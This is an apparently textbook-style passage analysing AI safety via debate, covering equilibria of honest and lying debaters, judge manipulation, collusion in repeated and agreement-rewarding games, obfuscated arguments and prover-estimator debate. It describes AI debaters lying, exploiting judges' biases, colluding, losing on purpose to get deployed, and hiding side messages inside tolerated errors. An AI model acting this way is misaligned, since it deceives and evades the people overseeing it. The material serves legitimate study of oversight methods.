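For example, Alice and Bob might debate how many primes lie below a very large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in two and Bob picks again, until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check for primality. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers, this takes about n rounds. If Alice's total is correct and she keeps telling the truth, Bob cannot win.

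In the proof, one debater always argues for yes and the other for no, so the winner under optimal play reveals the answer. But the theorem lets the designer choose a judge that suits the problem, whereas a human judge has fixed abilities and biases. The halving trick also fails for simulations that involve chance, because a dishonest debater could choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the final result is very improbable.

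### A test with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only four or six pixels that the debaters revealed in turn. The researchers trained the judge, an image classifier, on random non-black pixels and then kept it fixed. Training it together with the debaters would have required knowing the right answers during the game, and debate is meant to work without them.

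One debater had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The debaters were search programs that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge, so they played nearly optimally against it. In the main version, the liar had to declare a digit before the first move. The researchers ran a game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. In the harder version, the liar declared nothing and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit.

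| | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater's win rate, lie declared | Honest debater's win rate, lie not declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six pixels** | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| **Four pixels** | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of this work, Amodei and Irving explain the result by saying that an image probably has more pixels that support the true digit than pixels that support a false one. In most successful lies, the debater claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. This may be because debaters could not reveal black pixels, so an honest debater could not refute an 8 by showing a black spot where an 8 would be white.

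Declaring the lie helped the honest debater because the liar could no longer change its claim in response to the pixels. A declaration is an opening move and doesn't commit the debater to a full policy, so it doesn't change the order of commitment. The researchers assigned the sides instead of letting the debaters choose, so the experiment measured how often the honest debater beat the best available lie.

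### What zero-sum payoffs settle

Let u(π₁, π₂) be debater 1's expected payoff, so that debater 2's is −u(π₁, π₂). Suppose that (π₁, π₂) and (ρ₁, ρ₂) are both Nash equilibria. Then

u(π₁, π₂) ≥ u(ρ₁, π₂) ≥ u(ρ₁, ρ₂)

The first inequality holds because π₁ is a best response to π₂. The second holds because ρ₂ is a best response to ρ₁, so no other policy of debater 2 gives debater 1 a lower payoff. Swapping the two equilibria gives the same inequalities in reverse, so the payoffs are equal. This common payoff is the value of the game.

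If the judge treats the debaters alike and a coin decides who speaks first, neither has an advantage, so each wins half the time in every equilibrium. This holds for any question, so we can't use the win rate to determine whether the answers are true.

Zero-sum payoffs also remove most of the difference between Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose the debate is finite, the debaters take turns, and each observes everything relevant. The rest of the debate from any point is then a subgame. If a Nash equilibrium reaches that point with positive probability, the debaters must also be in equilibrium within the subgame, since a debater who could gain there could also gain in the whole game. Play from that point therefore yields the subgame's value, and the debater whose turn it is makes only statements that lead to the best value available.

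We can keep those statements and replace the debaters' plans for unreached situations with subgame-perfect ones. No debater gains by leaving the original path, because every other branch now also yields its own value, and none of those values is better for the debater who leaves. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the same answers and arguments on the path played. Since every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, the two concepts allow exactly the same answers.

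In the taxi game, subgame perfection changed the outcome because taxi 2's threat would have hurt both taxis. A debater can't make such a threat, because any plan that would hurt the debater who carries it out would help the opponent, who would then try to trigger the plan instead of avoiding it. This reasoning fails if the judge can reward or punish both debaters at once.

The result also covers debaters who choose their answers simultaneously, provided they observe everything from then on. In any Nash equilibrium, a debater's mix of answers must guarantee the value of the game even against an opponent who argues perfectly after every pair of answers. That mix is therefore still optimal if we replace the argument after each pair of answers with its value, as a subgame-perfect analysis would.

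### When truth and lies persuade equally well

Suppose each debater either tells the truth or tells one particular lie. A truthful debater beats a liar with probability h, and debaters who give the same answer each win half the time. The table shows the probability that a debater wins.

| | Opponent tells the truth | Opponent lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Tell the truth** | ½ | h |
| **Lie** | 1 − h | ½ |

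Switching from the lie to the truth changes a debater's chance of winning by h − ½, whatever the opponent does. If h is above one half, telling the truth is strictly dominant, and Nash, subgame-perfect, trembling-hand and Stackelberg analysis all predict two honest debaters. If h is below one half, lying is strictly dominant, and they all predict two liars. Irving and colleagues' central claim is in effect that h is above one half.

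At exactly one half, every combination of policies is an equilibrium. If the debaters tell the truth with probabilities p and r, the winning answer is correct with probability

pr + h[p(1 − r) + r(1 − p)]

which equals (p + r)/2 when h = ½. Accuracy can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, while each debater still wins half the time. No refinement helps, because payoffs remain constant however often the players tremble and whoever commits first. Even a dominant-strategy guarantee is worthless here, since the truth and the lie are both dominant.

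Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties could be common, for instance when a dishonest argument is so convoluted that the opponent can't locate the flaw. If h is 0.52, switching to the truth would raise a liar's chance of winning by only two percentage points, so two liars are in an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.02. If the extra effort of finding the truth offsets those two points, honesty has no advantage. Irving and colleagues concede that real systems will reach only approximately optimal play, and that their hope of honesty near the equilibrium is "far from a solid argument".

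The value of h also varies between questions, so a high average doesn't guarantee an honest answer to every question. If h is 0.9 for 60% of questions and 0.2 for the rest, its average is 0.62. Debaters who know the right answers but can't tell which lies would fool the judge do best by always telling the truth. Debaters who can tell will lie on the questions where h is 0.2, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 60%, though each debater still wins half the time. In the MNIST experiment, the debaters could search for lies that would fool the judge on a particular image, so the win rate of 88.9% doesn't imply that free debaters would be honest about every image.

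With three or more answers, the truth can also be part of a cycle. Suppose the truth always beats lie B, B always beats lie C, and C always beats the truth. This is rock-paper-scissors, and in the only equilibrium each debater gives each answer a third of the time. The correct answer then wins one third of debates.

Equal rewards cause a similar problem outside debate. *Unexploitable search*, a proposal by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, deals with tasks such as research advice, where many outputs score equally well and a misaligned system could pick harmful ones. It adds a zero-sum game in which a second player secretly chooses a test for bad outputs. If the first player's output fails the test, the second player wins by producing a similarly good output that passes. With unlimited computing power, the first player's only equilibrium policy is to choose evenly among all the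 high-scoring outputs. If every harmful output has a harmless one nearby with a similar score, this policy guarantees that at least half of the outputs are harmless, which is a weak guarantee.

### When the truth wins in a simple model

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study what determines whether the correct answer wins a debate. They model the judge as part of the game's rules rather than as a player. They call a debate truth-promoting if the winning answer is correct in every Nash equilibrium, in every possible state of the world. They allow for approximate answers by measuring how far the winning answer can be from the truth.

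In their main model, the world consists of numbered features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for some quantity that depends on them. The debaters know every feature. They choose their answers a₁ and a₂ simultaneously and then take turns revealing features, N each, with a coin deciding who starts. They can't lie about a feature. The judge begins with correct probabilities, updates them correctly on what the debaters reveal, and ends with an estimate e. The judge doesn't allow for the fact that debaters choose which features to reveal. Debater 1's payoff is

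|e − a₂| − |e − a₁|

and debater 2's is the negative of that. Each debater therefore wants an answer close to the judge's final estimate.

The debater with the higher answer tries to raise the estimate and the other tries to lower it. Speaking last is never a disadvantage. Let "low" be the final estimate under optimal play when the debater who wants a low estimate speaks last, and "high" the estimate when the other one does. Averaged over the coin toss, debater 1's payoff is

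½ × (distance of a₂ from the interval) − ½ × (distance of a₁ from the interval)

where the interval runs from low to high and any answer inside it has distance 0. The best choice of a₁ doesn't depend on a₂, so every answer in the interval is a dominant strategy once we assume optimal arguments. None of the solution concepts narrows the interval down.

A small case shows how bad this can be. Suppose that N is 1 and that each feature is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The question is whether an odd number of the first three features are 1, with 1 meaning yes and 0 meaning no. All three are in fact 1, so the correct answer is 1. The debaters can also reveal irrelevant features. The judge's final estimate depends on how many of the three relevant features they reveal:

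| Relevant features revealed | Judge's final estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| One | 0.82 |
| Two | 0.1 |

If the debater who wants a high estimate speaks last, that debater can always ensure that exactly one relevant feature is revealed, so high is 0.82. If the other debater speaks last, the first speaker's best move is to reveal an irrelevant feature. The last speaker then does the same, so low is 0.244. Every answer from 0.244 to 0.82 is optimal but wrong. Kovařík and Carey call such debates unstable because each new argument can overturn the judge's view.

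The equilibrium changes if the debaters know the speaking order when they choose their answers. The last speaker answers low or high with equal probability, and the first speaker may use any mix of answers from the interval that averages to its midpoint.

Kovařík and Carey find several conditions that help the truth:

- **Enough time.** If the answer depends on at most N features, debate is truth-promoting, because either debater alone can reveal them all. One feature more can be fatal. There are questions for which the error is then 1, the largest possible, in the worst case, and others for which it averages one half.
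- **Independent evidence.** If each feature is a separate piece of evidence for or against a claim, the debaters reveal their strongest pieces and there is only one equilibrium answer. That answer can still be wrong if one side has a few strong arguments and the other has many weaker ones.
- **Limited stakes.** If each feature can change the answer by only a limited amount, short debates are approximately accurate.

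The second condition is easiest to see in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because independent pieces of evidence then add up. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, the evidence for it has strengths 3, 2, 2 and 2, and the evidence against it has strengths 4 and 1. All the evidence together gives 9 − 5 = 4, a probability of about 98%. If each debater may present only one argument, the total is 3 − 4 = −1 and the judge ends at about 27%. The judge ends at 50% if each may present two, and at the correct 98% if each may present four. The equilibrium is unique in every case, so removing ties doesn't by itself make debate accurate.

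For the third condition, Kovařík and Carey let each argument reveal only one binary digit of a feature, and they give each feature half the weight of the one before. If the answer can vary by at most L in total, a debater can keep the error within L(n + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹ using 1 + 2 + … + n arguments. This is about 0.31L after six arguments and 0.11L after fifteen. (Kovařík and Carey simplify the bound further, but their last step of algebra is wrong.)

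Two other kinds of question put honest debaters at a disadvantage. In unfair questions, the truth takes longer to prove than the lie. If a claim is true only when ten conditions hold, its defender may have to establish all ten, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. Distracting questions let a dishonest debater raise an unlikely but alarming problem that the honest one must spend a turn explaining away. With enough distractions, the debate ends before the honest debater has made the main case.

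Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the order of the arguments greatly changes the payoffs, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. The MNIST results are consistent with this. With six pixels, the honest debater did 3 percentage points better when moving second if the liar had to declare a digit, and 14 points better if the liar did not. The liar also won more often when it did not have to declare. With four pixels, the gaps were 3 and 17 points, and the liar again won more often without declaring. But a small gap does not prove that a debate is accurate, because in the most extreme unfair questions, low and high coincide at the wrong answer and the order makes no difference.

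### The path through the judge

A debater affects its reward by affecting the judgment, along the path

Aᵢᵏ → J → Rᵏ

This path is part of the graph, so it exists under any solution concept and in any equilibrium. *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* uses the term "direct effect" when a decision can influence the agent's own utility without going through another agent's decision. Every statement in a debate before a fixed judge has a direct effect in this sense.

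In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define the related notion of an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive on a variable X if it would matter to the agent to choose its effect on X separately from its other effects. They prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the agent's utility. We can apply this test to debate by holding the opponent's policy and the debater's other statements fixed, so only one decision remains. The result is the same whatever policies we hold fixed. The test doesn't show how strong the incentive is, or whether the debater would do better to act on it with sound arguments or with tricks.

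For some systems, designers can remove a path like this. Everitt and colleagues discuss a recommender system that is rewarded for clicks and may learn to manipulate users' opinions to get more. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' original preferences, so that changing users' opinions would not increase its reward. In debate, the judgment is the only source of reward, so removing the path would leave the debaters with nothing to compete for. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts, mainly to save human time, but the debaters would then have an incentive to influence the model's prediction.

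Recent experiments suggest that the best way to influence a judge depends heavily on the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, built 68 debates about detective mysteries with known culprits. Some debaters used rhetorical strategies that exploit human biases, including verbosity and anchoring (fixing the judge's attention on a first impression). The human judges were sensitive to this manipulation. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between human judges and weaker AI judges, so results with AI judges may not carry over to people. The debaters' own beliefs may also matter. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports an advantage for sincerity, which favours the truth only where those beliefs are correct.

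Experiments that assign sides to debaters provide evidence about h, but not about which answers debaters would choose. In the study that compared human and AI judges, for example, debaters were instructed to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric" and forbidden to concede. A debater free to choose an answer could avoid a losing position.

Irving and colleagues rely on the opposing debater to limit manipulation. If Alice tries to manipulate the judge, Bob can win by pointing this out, and short statements give her less opportunity to manipulate. But this defence works only if exposing a trick persuades the judge more often than the trick does, which is the same condition that honesty in general depends on.

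## Debate that rewards agreement

Relaxing the zero-sum payoffs of debate, by letting a debater concede without penalty or by rewarding both debaters when they agree, can give the debaters a common interest in a false answer. Designers might want to make either change because agreement between two well-informed systems looks like a sign of truth.

Suppose the two debaters each tell either the truth or one particular lie, and the truth beats the lie with probability h = 0.8. When their answers differ, the truthful debater gets 0.8 and the liar gets 0.2, as in zero-sum debate. When their answers match, each now gets 1 instead of ½.

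| | Debater 2 tells the truth | Debater 2 lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Debater 1 tells the truth** | **1, 1** | 0.8, 0.2 |
| **Debater 1 lies** | 0.2, 0.8 | **1, 1** |

If both debaters tell the truth, switching to the lie lowers a debater's payoff from 1 to 0.2. If both lie, switching to the truth lowers it from 1 to 0.8. Both outcomes are therefore strict equilibria, meaning each debater's policy is the only best response to the other's. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, notes that a strict equilibrium passes every test game theorists had proposed for ruling out implausible equilibria.

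The lying equilibrium survives the refinements described earlier. The debaters answer simultaneously, so the game has no smaller subgame and subgame perfection rules nothing out. If a lying opponent tells the truth by mistake with probability ε, the expected reward is 1 − 0.8ε for lying and 0.8 + 0.2ε for honesty, so lying is better for any ε below 0.2. Having one debater commit first doesn't rule out lying either, because the other copies its answer and the leader gets 1 whether that answer is true or false.

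Whether lying together is an equilibrium depends on *a*, the payoff each debater gets when their answers match. While *a* is below 0.8, a debater facing a liar does better by telling the truth than by joining the lie, so the truth remains strictly dominant. The lying equilibrium appears once *a* reaches 0.8, or *h* in general. Designers usually don't know *h*, and on questions where it is barely above one half, a tiny bonus for agreement is enough to create the lying equilibrium.

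### Risk dominance

The game also has a mixed equilibrium. If the opponent tells the truth with probability q, the two options are worth

truth: q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 + 0.2q

lie: 0.2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.8q

These are equal at q = 0.2, so it is an equilibrium for both debaters to tell the truth one fifth of the time, which is worth 0.84 to each. This is also a tipping point, because telling the truth is better against an opponent who is even slightly more honest than this, and lying is better against one who is less honest.

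John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used this idea to choose between strict equilibria. Their criterion, risk dominance, favours the equilibrium that is safer for players who are unsure which one the others expect. In a game with two players and two options each, this is the equilibrium where the product of the players' losses from deviating alone is larger. The product here is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for honesty and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for lying, so risk dominance selects honesty.

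Now suppose the lie is more persuasive, so that the truthful debater gets 0.4 and the liar 0.6 when they differ. Both equilibria are still strict, but the tipping point moves to q = 0.6. The products become 0.16 for honesty and 0.36 for lying, so risk dominance selects lying.

For any reward a large enough to make both equilibria strict, a debater loses a − (1 − h) by leaving the honest equilibrium and a − h by leaving the lying one. The honest equilibrium is therefore risk-dominant exactly when h is above one half. In zero-sum debate, the same condition makes honesty the best policy against any opponent, but here it only makes honesty the safer choice for a debater who is unsure what the other will do. One advantage of rewarding agreement is that an honest equilibrium exists even when h is 0.4, where zero-sum debate has none.

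Van Damme describes two kinds of model that support risk dominance as a prediction. In one, players observe the payoffs with slight noise and end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the other, players learn or evolve, and occasional experiments eventually move them from the other equilibrium to the risk-dominant one. But Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, which selects an equilibrium that everyone prefers. The two equilibria above have the same payoffs, so payoff dominance can't separate them. If a popular falsehood pleased the judge so much that two liars each received a payoff of 1.1, payoff dominance would select lying, while risk dominance would still select the truth. Van Damme finds the case for putting payoff dominance first unconvincing. Risk dominance also has a problem in larger games, where three equilibria can risk-dominate one another in a cycle.

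### Unanimity and consensus

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) studies a protocol that accepts unanimous answers without argument. Several debaters choose between two answers in turn, each seeing the earlier choices. If they disagree, each presents evidence for its answer, and the debaters behind the winning answer have equal chances of a single prize. Truth is easier to support than falsehood, but only by enough to break ties, and the debaters slightly prefer to mislead the judge. Under subgame-perfect play, they all tell the truth if their number is even and all lie if it is odd.

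With two debaters, the first loses by lying, because the second can tell the truth, win the tie and take the whole prize. With three, ties can't occur, so the small advantage of truth never matters. If the first two give different answers, the third has the same chance of the prize on either side, so it follows its slight preference and lies. The others foresee this and lie too. If truth is instead slightly harder to support and the debaters slightly prefer to help the judge, two debaters lie and three tell the truth. Subgame perfection singles out one outcome in each case, but with three debaters that outcome depends on a preference that can be arbitrarily small.

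Experiments also suggest that a reward for consensus wastes information. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of language models look for errors in other models' responses (*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*). Pairs that sought consensus performed close to the average of their two members, because a strong model would abandon a correct judgment to agree with a weak one. Competitive debate did even worse, scoring 14 to 45 points below the better single model in four of six pairs. Pairs did best when they were instructed to fill gaps in each other's evidence and accept each other's correct points.

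Chen and colleagues also derive a theoretical ranking that puts this collaborative protocol first, consensus second and competition last. The ranking is less informative than it looks, because they judge competition by its worst equilibrium and the other two by their best. Judged by its best equilibrium, the agreement game above would be flawless. Their collaborative model also rewards debaters for the information their messages carry about the correct answer, and trainers can't calculate that reward without knowing the answer.

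*The Alignment Waltz* (2025) sets a shared goal other than agreement. It trains a conversation model and a feedback model to produce safe responses without needless refusals. This can work where developers can check how well the models meet the goal, but debate is meant for questions where checking is hard.

### Scoring that lets a debater concede

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued for non-zero-sum scoring in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020). Demski starts with a judge whom clever arguments can fool. The key assumption is that every bad argument has a defeater, an explanation that shows the judge what is wrong with it.

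One debater makes a proposal, and the two then take turns replying. The judge scores each reply immediately, as if nobody would answer it. A debater who refutes convincingly earns 1 point and the opponent loses 2 points, while conceding earns nothing. After each turn, the debate ends with probability p.

The penalty is larger than the reward so that a beaten debater will give up. Suppose that a debater has run out of honest replies and considers a false one, which the opponent will refute unless the debate ends first. If the penalty is k points, the false reply is worth

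1 − k(1 − p)

With k = 1, which would make the scoring zero-sum, this equals p, so lying always beats conceding. With k = 2, it equals 2p − 1, so conceding is better whenever p is below one half. If both debaters refute lies and concede to truths, neither gains by lying, and honesty is an equilibrium. Demski also argued that trainers could penalise any lie they detected inside the network, because both debaters are supposed to be honest. In Demski's view, such a penalty could stall training in standard debate, where one side is supposed to lie.

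Vojtěch Kovařík had reached the opposite conclusion, in an argument that Demski quotes. Suppose that pointing out a flaw would raise a debater's chance of winning by 5% but bring a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if confusion means a draw, but will keep quiet if it means that both debaters lose. Kovařík worried that any departure from zero-sum scoring gives debaters a reason not to criticize each other.

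Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to Demski in the comments. Shah argued that if false replies eventually run out, the honest debater gets the last word, and ordinary zero-sum scoring makes honesty the only equilibrium. If they never run out, every argument, true or false, has a convincing reply. No scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can then make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes true arguments from false ones.

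We can check this with Demski's own rule. When a convincing reply is always available and p is below one half, a debater should reply if the opponent will then concede, and concede if the opponent would reply again. Several patterns of play satisfy this:

- Both debaters refute false arguments and concede to true ones.
- The second debater concedes to any proposal, because the first would refute any objection.
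- The second debater refutes any proposal, and the first concedes because the second would refute any defence.

Only the first pattern is related to the truth. In the second, the first debater can lie freely. Shah pointed out that this is worse than zero-sum scoring, under which the second debater would at least object. Demski agreed that an honest objection benefits the debater who makes it only if the chance of a dishonest rebuttal is below one half, and called this "a pretty high bar".

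Demski then edited the post to concede that "I don't provide much of an argument for preferring non-zero-sum ...". Zero-sum scoring doesn't guarantee that honesty wins in the worst case either, because whoever speaks last may win. The outcome depends on whether a debater can always find a convincing false reply. Demski suspected that a sufficiently clever adversary could, but hoped that false replies would be harder to find during training. That hope is about how debaters learn, so an analysis of perfectly capable debaters can't support or refute it.

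### Collusion

Two debaters collude when they coordinate on an outcome that benefits them both and harms the judge. The lying equilibrium of the agreement game meets this definition even if the debaters never discuss it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) distinguishes debaters who optimise their own objectives from those who optimise jointly and can be treated as a single entity. Debate under full collusion is therefore a single-agent scheme.

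Zero-sum payoffs rule out any deal that benefits both sides. Repetition alone doesn't change this, because a series of zero-sum debates is itself zero-sum if both debaters value future rewards equally. But a small penalty on both debaters' effort is enough to make collusion possible again. Suppose that arguing properly reduces a debater's reward by 0.1, perhaps because training penalises long computations. Each debater wins half the time if both argue properly or neither does, and a debater who argues properly against one who doesn't wins with probability 0.8.

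| | Debater 2 argues | Debater 2 coasts |
|---|---|---|
| **Debater 1 argues** | **0.4, 0.4** | 0.7, 0.2 |
| **Debater 1 coasts** | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In a single debate, arguing is strictly dominant, although both debaters would prefer to coast. Now let them meet repeatedly and value each future debate at a fraction δ of the one before. Suppose that each coasts until the other argues, and then argues forever. Coasting is an equilibrium if

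0.5 ≥ 0.7(1 − δ) + 0.4δ

which holds when δ is at least two thirds. This is an instance of the folk theorem, the result that patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who breaks it. Debaters who care only about the current debate have δ = 0 and can't collude in this way.

Language models collude more when they are patient, roughly as the theory predicts. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had models set prices in a repeated market, where sellers can profit together at their customers' expense. Two models told to maximise long-run profit priced 22% above the competitive level, while two short-sighted ones priced at about that level. The markup was 10% when a patient model was paired with a short-sighted one, and 7% when a pair had unequal access to market data. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one only reduced it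 to 21%. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that optimising the models' prompts for profit made collusion more stable, and that the effect carried over to new markets.

Debaters may also care about what happens after the verdict. BlueDot's *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?* gives the example of models that debate whether a lab should deploy them. If both want to be deployed, the one arguing "no" could lose on purpose. Suppose it would otherwise win with probability w, and it values winning at 1 and deployment at s. Losing on purpose reduces its expected value from winning by w and increases its expected value from deployment by sw, so it benefits only if s is above 1.

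A much weaker side goal can still matter if it doesn't conflict with winning. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a protocol in which a debater reports a probability for each step of a computation and the judge tolerates small errors. The debater can bias its reports within that tolerance to convey information about an unrelated matter, and still win with a correct verdict. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper's proposed check for persistent bias leaves the debater less room to do this, but gives the judge more work.

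Collusion can outlast the reward that produced it. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of language models check each other's work. A rule required a complete log before they could accept any work, but the logs were too long to send, and the reward favoured acceptance. After collusion had formed, Cahyono stopped the reward without telling the agents. Pairs of three different models kept accepting each other's unverified work in 78%, 100% and 100% of episodes. When told that the reward had stopped, they still did so in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes. Pairs whose memory Cahyono had wiped never accepted unverified work.

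The agents could not have followed the rule, so some of this was a sensible adaptation. The collusion ended when Cahyono lifted the message limit that had caused it. Agents that had colluded then read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of faulty work. While the limit was in place, though, pairs facing the same rules behaved in opposite ways depending on what they remembered. Starting each debate with a blank memory would stop debaters from coordinating this way, but two copies of one network may be able to coordinate without memories of earlier debates.

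## Prover-estimator debate: a guarantee when the prover commits first

The games so far assumed that debaters can find their best policy, however much computing that takes. Irving and colleagues' result that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE depends on this assumption. Real debaters have limited computing power, so some policies are unavailable to them. If the policy that would expose a lie is unavailable, the liar may win in equilibrium, even with the same judge and payoffs. Prover-estimator debate is a zero-sum protocol for two debaters with similar, limited computing power. Its guarantee of honesty applies to Stackelberg equilibria in which the prover commits first.

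### Flaws that nobody can find

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano organised debates between people about physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters used tricks such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. But as they report in *Debate update* (2020), a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

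In their simplest example, the debaters argue over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be extremely hard to factor, is a product of smaller numbers. It is, and a computer can confirm this quickly with a test that doesn't reveal the factors. A dishonest debater who denies it can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above X. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but if the honest debater could always tell which, that debater could factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the ranges, so that almost every claim the judge checks will be true.

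Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could explain why a search for factors is a suspicious kind of argument. But they believe that obfuscated arguments exist for all the physics questions they studied, and that these look much like honest ones. Two honest arguments had about 30 steps each when less than half of the argument had been written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater on it.

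They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. The error is in "A implies F" if A is true, and in A itself if A is false. The debater can then defend both parts in the same way, with new statements of unknown truth. Each round doubles the number of parts, but only one part is ever false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 parts, and a judge who checks one at random finds the error about 0.1% of the time. In the simple game of truth and lies, h, the probability that the truth beats the lie, would then be far below one half.

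### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid the problem is to make the debater who defends an answer write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent then points to a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) is based on this idea. If solving a task takes T steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more, on the order of T log T, and the number of human judgments stays constant however large T is. For example, a judge could assess a long legal contract by reading a few sentences of it.

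The honest debater has a single policy that wins against every opponent, even one with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't matter who commits first.

The drawback is that the written argument is long. A system that proposes a large change to a program would have to explain why every piece of the code works, including the pieces nobody doubts. A recursive debate can be much shorter because the debaters break a claim into sub-claims and expand only the disputed ones, but this also lets a dishonest debater hide a flaw in the argument.

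### The protocol

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the recursion but give the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each of her claims is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws yes or no with that probability, and Alice gets a small initial reward if the draw matches her answer.
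2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too low, too high or about right.
3. Alice breaks the claim into sub-claims. A rule that both sides accepted in advance determines the answer to the claim from the answers to the sub-claims.
4. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim. The protocol draws an answer for each one and applies the rule.
5. Alice's reward depends on how far the result differs from Bob's estimate, and on whether she predicted the direction.
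6. Alice picks one sub-claim. Bob's probability for it becomes the new estimate in dispute, and the debate returns to step 2 with a higher stake.
7. In the last round, the judge decides the remaining claim directly, and the protocol compares Bob's estimate with the judge's decision.

The reward in each round is

stake × direction × (result − Bob's estimate)

where the direction is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The result is 1 for true and 0 for false. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's.

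In earlier recursive debates, the opponent had to choose which sub-claim to attack, and in an obfuscated argument it couldn't tell which one was false. Here Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. If one of 100 sub-claims is false and nobody knows which, he can give each a 99% probability of being true. Alice can then gain only by knowing where his estimates are wrong.

### Stability

Bob could also abuse his role by denying a true claim and spreading his error so thinly over the sub-claims that it is hard to detect in any one of them. The protocol therefore needs arguments that small errors can't overturn.

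Suppose Alice claims that a treatment works, and both sides agree to accept this if a majority of the published studies support it. Two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong. If Bob gives each supporting study a probability of at most e of being wrong, then on average at most a share e of them are wrong, so the probability that a quarter or more are wrong is at most 4e. In general, an argument has stability parameter ρ if

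error in the main claim ≤ ρ × largest error in any sub-claim

The two-thirds majority has ρ = 4. This bound holds even if Bob links his errors so that many studies fail together. If only 50 of 99 studies support the treatment, one bad study overturns the majority and ρ is 50. An argument with q steps that must all be correct has ρ = q. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) relates stability to a known quantity in complexity theory and uses this relation to build a protocol with a stronger guarantee.

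Stability limits how well Bob can hide an error. Suppose he gives a true claim a probability of 0.1, so his error is 0.9. If ρ is 4 and his estimates for the sub-claims are consistent with that probability, he must be wrong by at least 0.225 about one of them, and an honest Alice picks that one. After three rounds, his error is still at least 0.9/64, or about 0.014, and the judge then exposes it. With 99 studies at each step, the full tree of sub-claims would have 970,299 endpoints, but Bob's error can shrink by at most a factor of 64. The stakes have to grow fast enough to offset the shrinking error, so that Alice gains more when the judge exposes it than she lost earlier.

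### What each debater can guarantee

Let w be the initial reward for a correct answer, and let ε be a small error parameter. The main theorem of the 2025 version has two parts:

- **Completeness.** An honest Alice earns at least (1 − ε)w on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. This holds for questions where she can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is stable.
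- **Soundness.** For every policy that Alice might use, Bob has a policy that keeps her average payoff below w × (probability that her answer is correct) + η. More computing power for Bob makes η smaller.

Alice therefore earns about w by always being honest and about zero by always lying. Soundness doesn't require a stable argument, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol needs stability for usefulness but not for safety. If a true answer has no stable argument, Alice may be unable to defend it, but this doesn't make a false answer profitable.

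The soundness proof constructs Bob's policy from Alice's. The procedure starts with estimates that treat every combination of answers to the sub-claims as equally likely. If Alice can tell these estimates from the truth on average, the procedure shifts them in the direction her judgments indicate, then checks again. After a limited number of shifts, Alice can no longer tell the difference. Bob's final policy consults Alice's policy many times but otherwise needs little computing power.

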